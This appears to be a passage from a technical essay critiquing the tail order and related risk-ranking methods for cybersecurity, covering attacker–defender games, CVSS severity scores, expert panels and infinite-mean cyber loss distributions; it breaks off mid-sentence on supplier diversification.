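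Some people reject continuity for outcomes they consider beyond comparison with any other, such as human extinction. That view would justify one absolute boundary, between the catastrophe and everything else. The tail order puts such a boundary between every loss and the next, so a tiny chance of losing 3 machines outweighs any reduction in losses of 2 or fewer. An operator would probably have no reason to rank losses this way.

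#### When one run decides

The same discontinuity makes the ranking sensitive to chance in a simulation. In the malware result, the difference at 20 machines is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But if both configurations had infected all 20 machines in 10 runs each, the rule would have gone on to compare outbreaks of 19. If configuration 2 had instead infected all 20 in 11 runs, configuration 1 would have ranked first, whatever happened in the other runs.

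Such near-ties are more common than exact ties. If two configurations each have a 1 per cent chance of losing all 20 machines, their counts of total losses after 1,000 runs each will be equal only about 9 per cent of the time. The other 91 per cent of the time, which one the tail order ranks first will depend on sampling error, even if the one ranked second is far better at preventing smaller outbreaks.

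Rass and colleagues also apply the order to the annual flow of the Nile from 1871 to 1970, asking which half of the century was more severe. After smoothing the data, they add the width of the smoothing to the largest flow in each half and compare the sums, which are 1,449 for the earlier half and 1,215 for the later. A single year with a flow of 1,450 in the later half would have reversed the result, regardless of the flows in the other 49 years.

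### The case for looking at extremes

Rass and colleagues designed the order for risk managers, who are mainly concerned with extreme events. They argue that a well-built system absorbs small disturbances, so managers spend nothing on reducing them and worry about whether damage exceeds an acceptable level. The most serious threats, such as attacks through unreported vulnerabilities, have left little evidence for estimating a full distribution. Rass adds that planning for the worst case suits situations where data are missing, untrustworthy or inaccurate. A total order is also practical because it always produces a decision.

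The point about small disturbances is sound, but it supports a weaker rule, which for an operator with ten spare machines is restricted dominance from 10 machines upwards. The argument gives no reason to ignore the difference between a certain loss of 19 machines and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 20, since both losses far exceed the number of spares.

A lack of data is a better reason to use this order when the worst possible losses differ. An operator can then rank J above M knowing only that M can lose all 20 machines and J cannot, without estimating any probabilities. But almost any network of 20 machines can lose all 20. When both configurations have the same worst case, the ranking depends on its probability under each, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

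Rass and colleagues advise reporting, with each ranking, the threshold beyond which the higher-ranked configuration is never more likely than the other to exceed a given loss, as they did for the malware simulation. This is good advice because the threshold shows how extreme the "extreme events" are. When the certain loss of 19 machines is ranked above the gamble, the threshold is 19. The certain loss is less likely to exceed 19 machines, but it is certain to exceed 10, while the gamble has only a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so.

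### Moments that alternate for ever

The early papers claimed that the tail order is total for bounded losses that are either discrete or have a continuous density. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, 2021) refuted this claim. Two densities can cross infinitely often as the loss approaches its maximum, but the original proof assumed that one density stays above the other once the loss is close enough to the maximum.

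The counterexample extends the pattern of the table above, in which the moments changed order twice. It divides the range of losses into infinitely many intervals that become shorter towards the maximum. On every odd-numbered interval the first density is one and a half times the second, and on every even-numbered interval the second is one and a half times the first. (An initial interval makes each density integrate to 1.) The heights are still free, and Bürgin and colleagues choose them one at a time:

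1. Take the intervals fixed so far. The last of them determines the order of the moments for large k, so pick a k at which the density that is higher there has the larger moment.
2. Make all later intervals so low that together they cannot reverse the order at this k.
3. Add the next interval, which favours the other density, and pick a larger k at which that one has the larger moment.

The process never ends, so the order of the moments keeps changing and neither loss ranks above the other.

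These densities have infinitely many bumps, but Bürgin and colleagues show that the tail order can also fail to rank two smooth densities on a bounded range, each with a single peak. They start with a smooth, single-peaked density and mix in a small amount of each bumpy density. They confine the bumps to a stretch where the single-peaked density falls steeply enough that the bumps create no new peaks. Subtracting the moments of the two mixtures cancels the part they share, so the alternation remains.

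They also construct pairs that the order ranks even though the exceedance curves keep crossing all the way up to the maximum. Such pairs have no threshold of the kind described above, and a higher rank does not mean that extreme losses are less likely.

This result more seriously damaged a second part of the original theory, in which Rass treated each sequence of moments as one *hyperreal number*. The hyperreals extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, and each can be represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. To compare two sequences, one finds the positions at which the first is smaller, and an *ultrafilter* determines whether that set of positions is large enough to count. Finite sets are too small to count under every ultrafilter of the kind used here, so if one loss has the smaller moments from some k onwards, all ultrafilters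 give the same ranking. If the moments alternate forever, both sets of positions are infinite and the ranking can depend on the ultrafilter. Bürgin and colleagues construct two losses whose ranking reverses under a different ultrafilter, and nothing about the losses favours either ultrafilter.

Bürgin considers the gap in the order mathematically rather than practically important. This is clearly right for counts of machines, because risks with finitely many possible outcomes can always be ranked.

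### The joint correction

The two groups then published a joint correction, *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2022), which restricts the order to continuous densities on a bounded range that consist of finitely many polynomial pieces. The difference between two such densities also consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, so it changes sign only finitely often. On the last stretch before the maximum, therefore, either one density is higher or the two are identical, in which case the order depends on the stretch before it. The order is total on this class and does not depend on the ultrafilter. The corrected version of Rass and colleagues' paper on loss distributions contains a similar restriction.

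Under this restriction, analysts can still use a piecewise polynomial to approximate any continuous density on a bounded range as closely as they like, but a close approximation can require a very complicated polynomial. In a numerical test, Rass and colleagues needed one of order 2,456 to keep the error below 0.1. More importantly, they acknowledge that the ranking can depend on which of a density's many good approximations the analyst uses. The approximations may differ very little overall, but the order depends only on their behaviour next to the maximum.

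One suggestion is to divide the losses into finitely many categories instead. This always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on where the category boundaries are. With a separate category for each number of machines lost, a certain loss of 19 is preferred to the gamble between losing 1 and losing 20. If one category covers all losses from 16 to 20, the certain loss falls into it with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.001, so the ranking reverses.

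#### Losses without an upper limit

Many models of severe losses put no upper limit on the loss. Rass and colleagues considered cutting such distributions off at a high point and ranking what remains, but the ranking depends on the cutoffs. Even two copies of the same distribution rank differently if one is cut off lower than the other.

They therefore cut both distributions at the same point and accept a ranking only if it is the same for every sufficiently high cut. This works when, beyond some loss, one density stays below a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the other. The gamma and Weibull distributions from the first section meet this condition, and the Weibull ranks higher because its density falls much faster. The condition fails for two losses with similar probabilities when one takes only even values and the other only odd values. Each time the cut moves up by 1, the loss with the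 larger remaining maximum changes, so the ranking alternates.

A common cut does not remove all the arbitrariness. The ranking of J and M, for example, can depend on which losses the analyst cuts when other offices have independent losses that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 machines. If the analyst cuts both total losses at the same high point, M ranks above J, because the density of its total loss above 20 machines is only 0.44 times J's. If the analyst cuts the other offices' losses at 500 machines before adding them, J ranks above M, because the worst totals are 510 under J and 520 under M. These two models give opposite rankings even though they are practically identical, since the probability of losing more than 500 machines at the other offices is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

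### Games with distributions as payoffs

Rass mainly wanted to model conflicts between an attacker and a defender. In game theory, each player chooses a strategy, and the combination determines a payoff, normally a number. A single number is hard to justify in security. Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, ask whether it should count infected machines or money, and how to price a loss of reputation. They let each combination of strategies lead to a loss distribution instead. In one of their examples, a company can protect its intellectual property by making one employee responsible, making a small team responsible, or training everyone. An overworked employee may make mistakes, the members of a team may rely on each other until nobody does the job, and the effects of training may wear off, so each option has several possible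 results.

When payoffs are distributions, the players need an order to compare them, and Rass proposed the tail order. The main solution concept for such games is the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many strategies and numerical payoffs has one if the players may choose among their strategies at random. Rass and colleagues argued that the theorem also holds for distributions under the tail order, but Bürgin and colleagues give a counterexample in which each player has only two strategies. In the version below, losses can be 1, 2 or 3, and each cell lists their probabilities in that order. The attacker wants the loss to rank as low as possible in the tail order, and the defender wants it as high as possible.

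| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Attack 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

Both players care first about the probability of a loss of 3, which is 0.5 when the attack and the defence have the same number and 0.1 when they don't. The attacker therefore wants to match and the defender wants to avoid a match. This contest by itself has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin and the probability of a loss of 3 is 0.3. An equilibrium of the full game must also be an equilibrium of this contest, because a player who can shift the probability of the worst loss in their favour will always do so. The pair of coin tosses is therefore the only possible equilibrium of the full game.

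They give losses of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the attacker switches to attack 1 while the defender still tosses a coin, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3. (Both papers print 0.35 instead of 0.45, but the probabilities must sum to 1.) The worst loss is as likely as before, and a loss of 2 is now more likely, so the attacker has gained. The only candidate is therefore not an equilibrium, and the game has none. If the attacker stays with attack 1, the defender will switch to defence 2, the attacker to attack 2, the defender to defence 1, and the attacker back to attack 1.

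Nash's theorem fails here for the same reason that continuity does. Suppose the defender chooses defence 1 with probability r. Attack 1 is best for the attacker if r is above 1/2, and attack 2 is best if r is below 1/2. With numerical payoffs, both attacks and any mixture of them would be equally good at r = 1/2, and the equilibrium relies on that indifference. Under the tail order, the probability of a loss of 2 breaks the tie, so the attacker is never willing to randomise between the attacks.

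Games of this kind are typical. Bürgin studies games with lexicographic preferences in which the entries of each payoff are independent random draws from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, such a game has no equilibrium that requires the players to randomise. It can still have an equilibrium in fixed strategies, but when the players have opposed interests, such equilibria become rare as the number of strategies grows. The probability of one is 2/3 when each player has two strategies, 3/10 with three and about 1 in 10,000 with ten.

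Bürgin and colleagues show that, when losses are continuous, the tail order may rank all the payoffs from fixed strategies but fail to rank a mixture of two of them against a third. A player may then be unable to tell whether randomising is an improvement.

#### The lexicographic equilibrium

The joint correction proposes a weaker solution concept, which treats the game as several numerical games played at once and ranked by importance. In the example, the most important game concerns the probability of a loss of 3, and the next concerns the probability of a loss of 2. A pair of strategies is a *lexicographic Nash equilibrium* if, whenever one player deviates to gain in one of these games, the other player can respond in a way that leaves the deviator worse off in a more important one.

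The two coin tosses meet this definition. The attacker can raise the probability of a loss of 2 by switching to attack 1, but the defender can respond with defence 2, which reduces the probability of a loss of 3 from 0.3 to 0.1. The paper's software finds such strategies by solving the most important game first. It then optimises the next game without letting the result in the first get worse, and continues down the list.

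This equilibrium relies on the threat of a response, so the players must meet repeatedly and notice each other's moves. That is a strong assumption for the attacks the theory was meant for. Rass and colleagues themselves emphasise that the players cannot observe each other's moves in their paper on advanced persistent threats (long, stealthy intrusions tailored to one target). An attacker who expects to remain unnoticed has no reason to give up the gain from attack 1.

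The defender does not need an equilibrium, however. Tossing a fair coin keeps the probability of a loss of 3 at 0.3 whatever the attacker does, and no other strategy guarantees a probability that low. The attacker can then only choose whether the probability of a loss of 2 is 0.25 or 0.15. This guarantee is enough for an operator who wants protection against the worst the attacker can do, and it requires no assumptions about what the attacker knows or wants.

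### Dividing the losses into segments

In 2019, Ali Alshawish and Hermann de Meer proposed a less pessimistic version of the tail order, which Bürgin describes and develops. Their version divides the range of losses into segments. Each segment's contribution to the mean is the sum of its losses, each multiplied by its probability. The configuration with the smaller contribution from the top segment ranks higher, and lower segments only break ties. The rule compares means if there is only one segment, and is the same as the tail order if every possible loss has its own segment.

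For J and M, the ranking depends on where the top segment starts.

| Top segment | Contribution under J | Contribution under M | Higher-ranked configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 machines | 0 | 0.2 | J |
| 10 to 20 machines | 10 | 0.2 | M |
| 0 to 20 machines | 10 | 5.15 | M |

Alshawish and de Meer derive the boundaries from a function that describes the decision maker's attitude to risk. They divide the function's range into equal steps and place a boundary at the loss where each step ends. With a disutility of x² and four segments, the boundaries for the 20-machine network are at 10, 14.1 and 17.3 machines. The segments are narrower at the top, so the rule distinguishes more finely among large losses. With these boundaries, the gamble between 1 and 20 machines ranks above a sure loss of 19, as most people would want, because 19 and 20 are both in the top segment, where the gamble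 contributes 0.02 and the sure loss contributes 19. J still ranks above M.

Segments make the ranking less pessimistic, because a large saving can make up for a small risk within the same segment. The cause of the pessimism remains between segments, where no saving in a lower segment can make up for even the slightest increase in a higher one. Unlike the tail order, the rule can also contradict second-order dominance. Suppose the top segment starts at 10 machines. J's certain loss of 10 contributes 10 to it, while a configuration that loses 5 or 15 machines with equal chance contributes only 7.5. The second configuration ranks higher, although it has the same mean as J and more uncertainty. The rule never contradicts first-order dominance, because raising a loss can't reduce the combined contribution of all the segments above a given boundary.

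Bürgin also proposes using the segments in games without giving the higher ones absolute priority. Each segment becomes a separate objective, and a solution is a pair of strategies from which neither player can improve one objective without harming another. Such solutions always exist, and one can find them by giving each objective a positive weight and solving the resulting numerical game. There are usually many. Bürgin solved randomly generated games with thousands of different weights, and the solutions were spread widely over the possible strategies, so the choice of weights largely determines which strategy the method recommends.

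Choosing the weights means choosing a disutility function that multiplies each loss by the weight of its segment. The games regain their equilibria because the players will again accept a slightly higher chance of the worst loss in return for a large enough reduction in losses elsewhere.

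## Severity scores and ordinal scales

Machines and money are natural units of loss, but security teams often have only severity scores to compare. The most widely used scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A higher score is worse, so the score can replace the loss x. But nobody has shown that going from 8 to 9 adds as much harm as going from 9 to 10, and second-order dominance depends on such comparisons.

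### How CVSS produces a score

The current version of CVSS is 4.0, set out in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) by FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams. An analyst answers a fixed list of questions about a vulnerability, such as whether attackers can exploit it over a network, whether they need an account first and how much confidential data they could read. The answers form a *vector*, and CVSS assigns each vector a score in steps of 0.1. A score of 0 is rated "none", 0.1 to 3.9 is "low", 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 is "high", and 9.0 or above is "critical".

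Version 3 had the same bands. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), version 2 had no critical band, and "high" ran from 7.0 to 10.0.

To build version 3 of CVSS, a group of experts labelled a sample of real vulnerabilities by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score each one in the range for its label. Their equation misses the range by up to half a point and contains a term raised to the 15th power. It also turns verbal answers into numbers, such as 0.62 for an attack from an adjacent network, and the specification gives no reason for that value.

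Version 4.0 replaced the equation with a ranking. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the steps:

1. The maintainers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity.
2. Experts compared the sets, and the Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players by their results, converted the comparisons into points.
3. Five members of the group marked where each band should begin in the resulting order, and the group averaged their answers.
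4. A clustering algorithm fitted the sets in each band to the scores available there, of which "high" has 20 and "critical" 11.
5. A final adjustment made the score change whenever an answer changes.

### Do the intervals mean anything?

On an *ordinal scale*, the order of the values has meaning but the distances between them do not. Critics of CVSS say that its inputs are ordinal and that arithmetic on them is unjustified. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. They tested whether CVSS version 3 ranks them well.

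Twelve experts compared pairs drawn from 66 vectors, which cover 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities in NVD. Mell and colleagues combined the answers by a voting rule and looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that fits the combined ranking. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the official scores reflect the experts' ranking, but very little evidence about the distances between scores, because the experts judged only whether one vulnerability was worse, or much worse, than another.

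Differences between scores in version 4.0 are no easier to interpret. A gap in Elo points predicts how often an expert will call one set more severe than another, so it measures agreement among experts. If every expert thinks one set is slightly worse than another, the gap will be large even though the harm is nearly the same. The clustering also ran separately in each severity band, so a step of 0.1 may not represent the same gap among high scores as among critical ones.

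CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids numerical scores. Its *Representing Information* sets design goals for managing vulnerabilities that call for qualitative inputs and outputs, with no unjustified shifts to calculation. The tables for version 4.0 in its *CVSS v4* map answers to a severity band.

### Relabelling the scores

Relabelling scores affects dominance in the same way as converting machine counts into money. A first-order ranking holds under any strictly increasing relabelling φ, because φ(X) is greater than φ(x) exactly when X is greater than x, so each exceedance probability stays the same and only its position on the scale changes. A second-order ranking is guaranteed to hold only if φ is also convex, meaning it stretches the top of the scale at least as much as the bottom. A team can therefore rely on a second-order ranking of raw CVSS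 scores if it believes each further point adds at least as much harm as the last, but the way CVSS is constructed gives no particular reason to believe this.

### Two scenarios and fifteen experts

Rass and colleagues apply their method to experts' CVSS scores for two security installations, which they call scenarios. Six experts scored the first and nine scored the second.

| Scenario | Scores in increasing order | Mean |
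|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4, 7.1, 7.9, 9, 9, 10 | 8.23 |
| 2 | 7.4, 7.9, 8.2, 8.5, 8.7, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 8.74 |

Treating each expert's score as equally likely gives two distributions, and they cross.

| Score | Share of scores at or above it, scenario 1 | Share at or above it, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 78% |
| 8.7 | 50% | 56% |
| 9 | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 17% | 22% |

Scenario 1 has the lower share everywhere except above 8.7 and up to 9, where its share is higher by 1/18. From 9 to 10, its share is lower by 1/18. Because this second interval is wider, scenario 1 has the lower expected excess at every threshold from 6.4 up to 10, and it second-order dominates scenario 2 on the raw scale.

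Let a be the added harm in going from 8.7 to 9, and b the added harm in going from 9 to 10. At a threshold of 8.7, scenario 1's advantage in expected excess is (b − a)/18. On the raw scale, a is 0.3 and b is 1, so the advantage is positive. If a is greater than b, the advantage is negative and dominance fails.

This could easily happen in practice. Suppose a firm has to treat every score of 9 or more as an emergency, at a cost equivalent to 2 extra points. The scores of 9 and 10 become 11 and 12, and everything else stays the same. The scores keep their order, but a is now 2.3 while b is still 1. Scenario 1 still has the lower mean, 9.23 against 9.63, and neither scenario dominates.

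The violation ratio for scenario 1 is 3.1 per cent on the raw scale, but it depends on the same intervals. Measures that don't use the distances between scores, described in the section on near-dominance, are safer for ordinal scores.

### Merging scores into bands

Rass and colleagues first sort the scores into three bands, with "medium" from 4 to just below 8 and "high" from 8 to 10. Half of the scores for scenario 1 are then high, compared with 78 per cent for scenario 2, and the rest in both scenarios are medium. Scenario 1 now first-order dominates scenario 2, which it did not do on the raw scores.

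Merging scores into bands relabels them so that some different scores share a label. This cannot reverse a first-order ranking, though it can produce a tie if the distributions differ only inside bands. It can also create a ranking, because the distributions are then compared only at the band edges, and a crossing between two edges goes undetected. Here the crossing lies between 8.7 and 9, so the result depends on whether a band begins there.

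| Bands | Edges that matter here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rass and colleagues | 8 | scenario 1 dominates |
| CVSS version 2 | 7 | scenario 1 dominates |
| CVSS versions 3 and 4.0 | 7 and 9 | the distributions cross |
| Critical or not critical | 9 | scenario 2 dominates |

The same fifteen scores can therefore lead to every possible answer, depending on how they are grouped. The version 2 bands may be the right ones for these data, since Rass and colleagues cite the guide to that version. But a team using the current bands would find no first-order ranking, and a team counting only critical scores would choose scenario 2.

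Dominance after merging is still valid for someone who regards all the scores in a band as equally bad, which under the three bands means treating a 10 as no worse than an 8. Anyone who sees a difference between scores in the same band needs the raw scores.

Second-order dominance is even less robust, because merging scores 9 and 10 removes the step between them. If the current bands are numbered from 0 ("none") to 4 ("critical"), scenario 1 no longer second-order dominates scenario 2.

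### How smoothing reverses the ranking

Rass and colleagues consider the banded comparison less informed than one that uses the full scores, so they repeat it with a *kernel density estimate*, which replaces each score with a bell curve centred on it and averages the curves into one smooth density. The *bandwidth* h is the standard deviation of each curve. They then apply the tail order, which compares the worst outcomes first. The ranking reverses, and scenario 2 now ranks as safer.

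The bandwidths are 0.798 for scenario 1 and 0.346 for scenario 2. A wide bell curve falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so scenario 1 has the thicker tail far above the scores, even though a smaller share of its experts gave a 10.

Rass and colleagues consider the reversal intuitively meaningful. Scenario 2 rests on more data, so it gets the narrower smoothing, and preferring it takes account of the greater uncertainty about scenario 1. On this reading, the method is cautious about thin evidence. Caution of that kind would be sensible, but the bandwidths mostly have another cause. They come from Silverman's rule,

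h = 0.9 × s × n^(−1/5),

where n is the number of scores and s measures their spread. (It is the smaller of the standard deviation and the interquartile range divided by 1.34.)

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread s | 1.269 | 0.597 | 2.13 |
| n^(−1/5) | 0.699 | 0.644 | 1.08 |
| Bandwidth h | 0.798 | 0.346 | 2.30 |

Having six experts instead of nine makes the bandwidth only 8 per cent wider. The rest of the difference arises because the six disagreed more. If further experts disagreed just as much, scenario 1 would need about 390 experts to match the bandwidth of scenario 2. Scores of 9.0 and 9.1 from only two experts would give a bandwidth of about 0.03, less than a tenth of that for the nine experts, so the method would treat the scenario with the least evidence as the most certain.

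#### Scores above ten

The reversal also depends on scores above 10, the CVSS maximum. The bell curves extend past this maximum, so the smoothed densities put about 12 per cent of scenario 1's probability and 11 per cent of scenario 2's above it. To apply the tail order, Rass and colleagues cut both densities off at a common point, which can be any point above 1. If the cut is at 10, scenario 2 has the higher density there and scenario 1 ranks first, as it did with the three bands. Scenario 2 ranks first only if the cut is above about 10.5.

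They suggest that the probability beyond the data represents *zero-day exploits*, which use vulnerabilities that the defenders do not yet know about. This has some merit for monetary losses, since the worst loss on record is rarely the worst possible. But severity scores cannot exceed 10, even for a zero-day exploit. The amount of probability above 10 also depends on how much the experts disagreed, which has no clear connection to the number of unknown vulnerabilities.

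Far enough into the tail, the bandwidths alone determine the ranking. If every expert had scored scenario 1 five points lower, its scores would run from 1.4 to 5, and it would first-order dominate scenario 2 by a wide margin. But its bandwidth would still be 0.798, so the smoothed comparison would still favour scenario 2 with any cut above about 14.

Smoothing preserves any existing dominance if both samples get the same bandwidth, because it then amounts to adding independent noise with the same distribution to both. With a common bandwidth of either 0.346 or 0.798, scenario 1 even first-order dominates, because the noise averages out the small crossing near 9, as background risk did for M and J. This is an argument against using different bandwidths, but only a weak argument for scenario 1, since the noise is an artefact of the method.

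### What six and nine opinions can support

Each result on the raw scores depends on a single expert's score. If the expert who gave scenario 2 an 8.7 had given it a 9, the crossing would disappear and scenario 1 would first-order dominate. If one of the two experts who gave scenario 2 a 10 had given it a 9, scenario 1 would lose even its second-order dominance. The first change is only 0.3 points, less than the largest discrepancy that Mell and colleagues found between the official scores and their experts' ranking.

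The difference between the banded scores is no more reliable. Ten of the fifteen scores are high. Randomly assigning six scores to scenario 1 and nine to scenario 2 would give scenario 1 three or fewer of the high scores 29 per cent of the time. The confidence bands used for the malware simulation, if applied here, would extend 55 percentage points on either side of scenario 1's curve and 45 on either side of scenario 2's, wide enough to be consistent with almost any ranking.

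More experts would help, and so would having each expert score both scenarios. Each of the fifteen scores has a different expert code, so it seems that nobody scored both. Scenario 2 may have the higher mean because it is less secure or because its experts are stricter, and we can't tell which from these data. If six experts had scored both scenarios and all six had given scenario 2 the higher score, the probability of that result by chance alone would be 1 in 64.

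Small panels can still be useful for simpler tasks. Mell and colleagues found that their measures of error fell as they combined more experts' rankings, and that most of these measures had levelled off with twelve experts. So a dozen people may be enough to agree on an order of severity. The tail order depends on how often a score of 10 should occur, which is much harder to estimate.

### Disagreement among experts and uncertainty about harm

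A more fundamental problem is that the distributions describe the experts' opinions rather than the losses, and collecting more opinions would not fix this. The 50 per cent in the table is the chance that an expert picked at random from the panel gave scenario 1 a score of 9 or more. Calculating expected disutility requires the chance that the harm itself will be that severe.

The spread of experts' estimates can differ completely from the uncertainty of the loss itself. Suppose configuration J always loses 10 machines, while K loses none or all 20 with equal chance. If six experts know this and each reports the expected loss, all six say 10 for both configurations. Their answers have no spread and do not distinguish J from K, although the loss under K is very uncertain. If the experts instead know J less well and guess 8, 10 or 12, their answers vary even though J always loses 10 machines.

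Some of the spread in CVSS scores comes from the raters rather than from differences between vulnerabilities. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 people rated the same vulnerabilities again after nine months, and 68 per cent of them changed a severity rating. Almost a third of the users in the study had never read the CVSS documentation, which may be part of the reason.

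CVSS scores from a panel would not give a loss distribution even if the panel agreed perfectly. A base score assumes a reasonable worst case and combines the damage an attack could do with how easy the attack is. FIRST says the score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The panel's scores are therefore opinions about roughly the same bad case, and they do not show how often milder cases occur.

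Rass and colleagues sensibly keep the whole set of expert scores, because an average would hide disagreement. If the spread is wide, the experts may have understood the scenario differently, and it is worth asking them why. But if the spread is used as a measure of danger, an installation would, oddly, count as safer whenever the experts talked and settled on a common score.

To get a loss distribution from experts, an operator has to ask each of them for one. An expert might put the chance of losing more than 5 machines at 30 per cent and the chance of losing more than 15 at 2 per cent. Averaging the experts' answers gives exceedance probabilities that reflect both each expert's stated uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. If a second expert puts the chance of losing more than 15 machines at 10 per cent, the average is 6 per cent. If one configuration dominates another under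 every expert's probabilities, it also dominates under the averages, whatever weights the operator gives the experts.

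## Losses with no finite average

A loss distribution can have an infinite mean even if every loss in it is finite. This can happen with losses in money, where one incident may cost thousands of times as much as another. The standard example is the *Pareto distribution*, whose exceedance probability is

S(x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the *tail index* α determines how quickly large losses become rare. With m = $1 million and α = 1, the loss exceeds $10 million with probability 1/10, $100 million with probability 1/100 and $1 billion with probability 1/1,000. A smaller α makes very large losses more likely (a heavier tail).

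The mean is the area under S(x), which is infinite when α = 1. The stretch from $1 million to $10 million adds $2.3 million to the mean. The stretch from $10 million to $100 million adds the same amount, because it is ten times as wide and the curve is one-tenth as high, and so does every further factor of ten. The mean is also infinite when α is below 1, because each factor of ten then adds more than the last. It is finite only when α is above 1, where each factor of ten adds less than the last and the mean is αm/(α − 1).

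Any sample of losses has a finite average, but if the distribution has no finite mean, that average grows without limit as the sample grows, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. A simulation therefore cannot estimate the mean, however long it runs.

### Estimates for cyber losses

Most estimates of α for cyber losses are below 1. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, analysed insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find more than 150 events that hit at least two insured organisations, and measured each event by its number of victims. A Pareto tail with α = 0.74 fits these counts plausibly, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper gives the exponent of the density, 1.74, which is α + 1.)

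The average monetary loss can be finite even when the average number of victims is not. If the cost of an event grows as the number of victims raised to the power b, the tail index of the cost is 0.74/b, so the mean cost is finite if b is below 0.74. Henderson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger.

They estimate that an event costing about $200 billion would occur once in 206 years on average, and find this reassuring for insurers. But the standard deviation of that estimate across resampled data is 621 years. If α is 0.74 for monetary losses, still rarer events add even more to the expected annual loss, without limit.

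Studies of monetary losses mostly use Advisen, a commercial database of publicly reported cyber events. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) applied the *Hill estimator* to 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020. The estimator divides each loss above a high threshold by the threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. With a threshold of 5 and losses of 10, 20 and 100, the average logarithm is 1.69 and the estimate of α is 0.59. If the largest loss had been 50, the estimate would have been 0.68. Malavasi and colleagues found typical values of α below 0.5 across types of event and business sectors.

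Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, compared three databases using two estimators and found an infinite mean in most cases. The tail index was falling for malicious events but steady or rising for negligent ones. An early study of data breaches, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), estimated a tail index α of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost.

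Other evidence points to a finite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used complaints to the French Gendarmerie, most of them about fraud, and its estimates imply an α of about 1.24. The results may differ because police complaints and publicly reported corporate losses involve different kinds of victims and incidents. The estimation method also matters, and *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found that estimates from the Advisen data depend heavily on it.

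Even a good fit does not establish that the mean is infinite. For breaches by hackers, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) could not distinguish a lognormal tail from a Pareto tail with an upper limit, both of which have finite means. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution either. More data would help, but Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, note that public data are too scarce to calibrate insurers' models properly and that the threat changes so quickly that any dataset is soon obsolete. An infinite mean is therefore a reasonable assumption for large cyber losses, but only a working one.

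### Which comparisons fail

If a loss has an infinite mean, its expected excess over every threshold t is also infinite, because excluding the area under S(x) below t subtracts only a finite amount from the mean. Such a loss cannot second-order dominate another, since its expected excess is never lower than the other's. This holds even when one loss is exactly twice the other, a pair that first-order dominance can rank.

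Comparing an infinite mean with a finite one is worse, because the definition then produces a misleading ranking. A guaranteed loss of $1 trillion has a finite expected excess at every threshold, while a Pareto loss with m = $1 million and α = 1 has an infinite one. Under the definition, the guaranteed loss would therefore second-order dominate the Pareto loss, even though the Pareto loss has only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding $1 trillion.

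When a loss has an infinite mean, its variance, its higher moments and the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes are infinite too, so damage × likelihood and the tail order cannot rank such losses. Expected disutility for a risk-averse operator cannot rank them either, because, as Chen and Wang note, every rising convex function of such a loss has an infinite average.

First-order dominance still works, because exceedance probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. Anyone whose disutility has an upper limit can also calculate its average. For everyone else, Chen and Wang suggest comparing the disutilities of two losses at each quantile level and averaging the differences. For instance, if one loss is always $1 million higher than another, the average difference in money is $1 million, even though both means are infinite. This criterion always agrees with first-order dominance.

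The criterion is less convincing when the curves cross. Suppose configuration R has a Pareto loss with m = $1 million and α = 0.7, while configuration T has m = $3 million and α = 0.9. R is less likely to exceed any limit up to about $140 million, and T is less likely to exceed any higher limit. With d(x) = x, the criterion favours T by an infinite amount, so no change to the curves below $140 million could alter the ranking.

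### Spreading exposure over several suppliers

The usual advice to spread risks is also reversed when losses have an infinite mean. Suppose a firm can give all its data to one supplier or split it equally between two. Each supplier has a breach, independently of the other. The breach would cost the firm a Pareto-distributed loss if the supplier held all the data, and half as much if it held half.

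Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that if α is at most 1, using one supplier first-order dominates dividing the data, whatever the shares. For α = 1 and losses in millions of dollars, with m = 1, the loss from one supplier exceeds x with probability 1/x. The average of two losses exceeds x with probability

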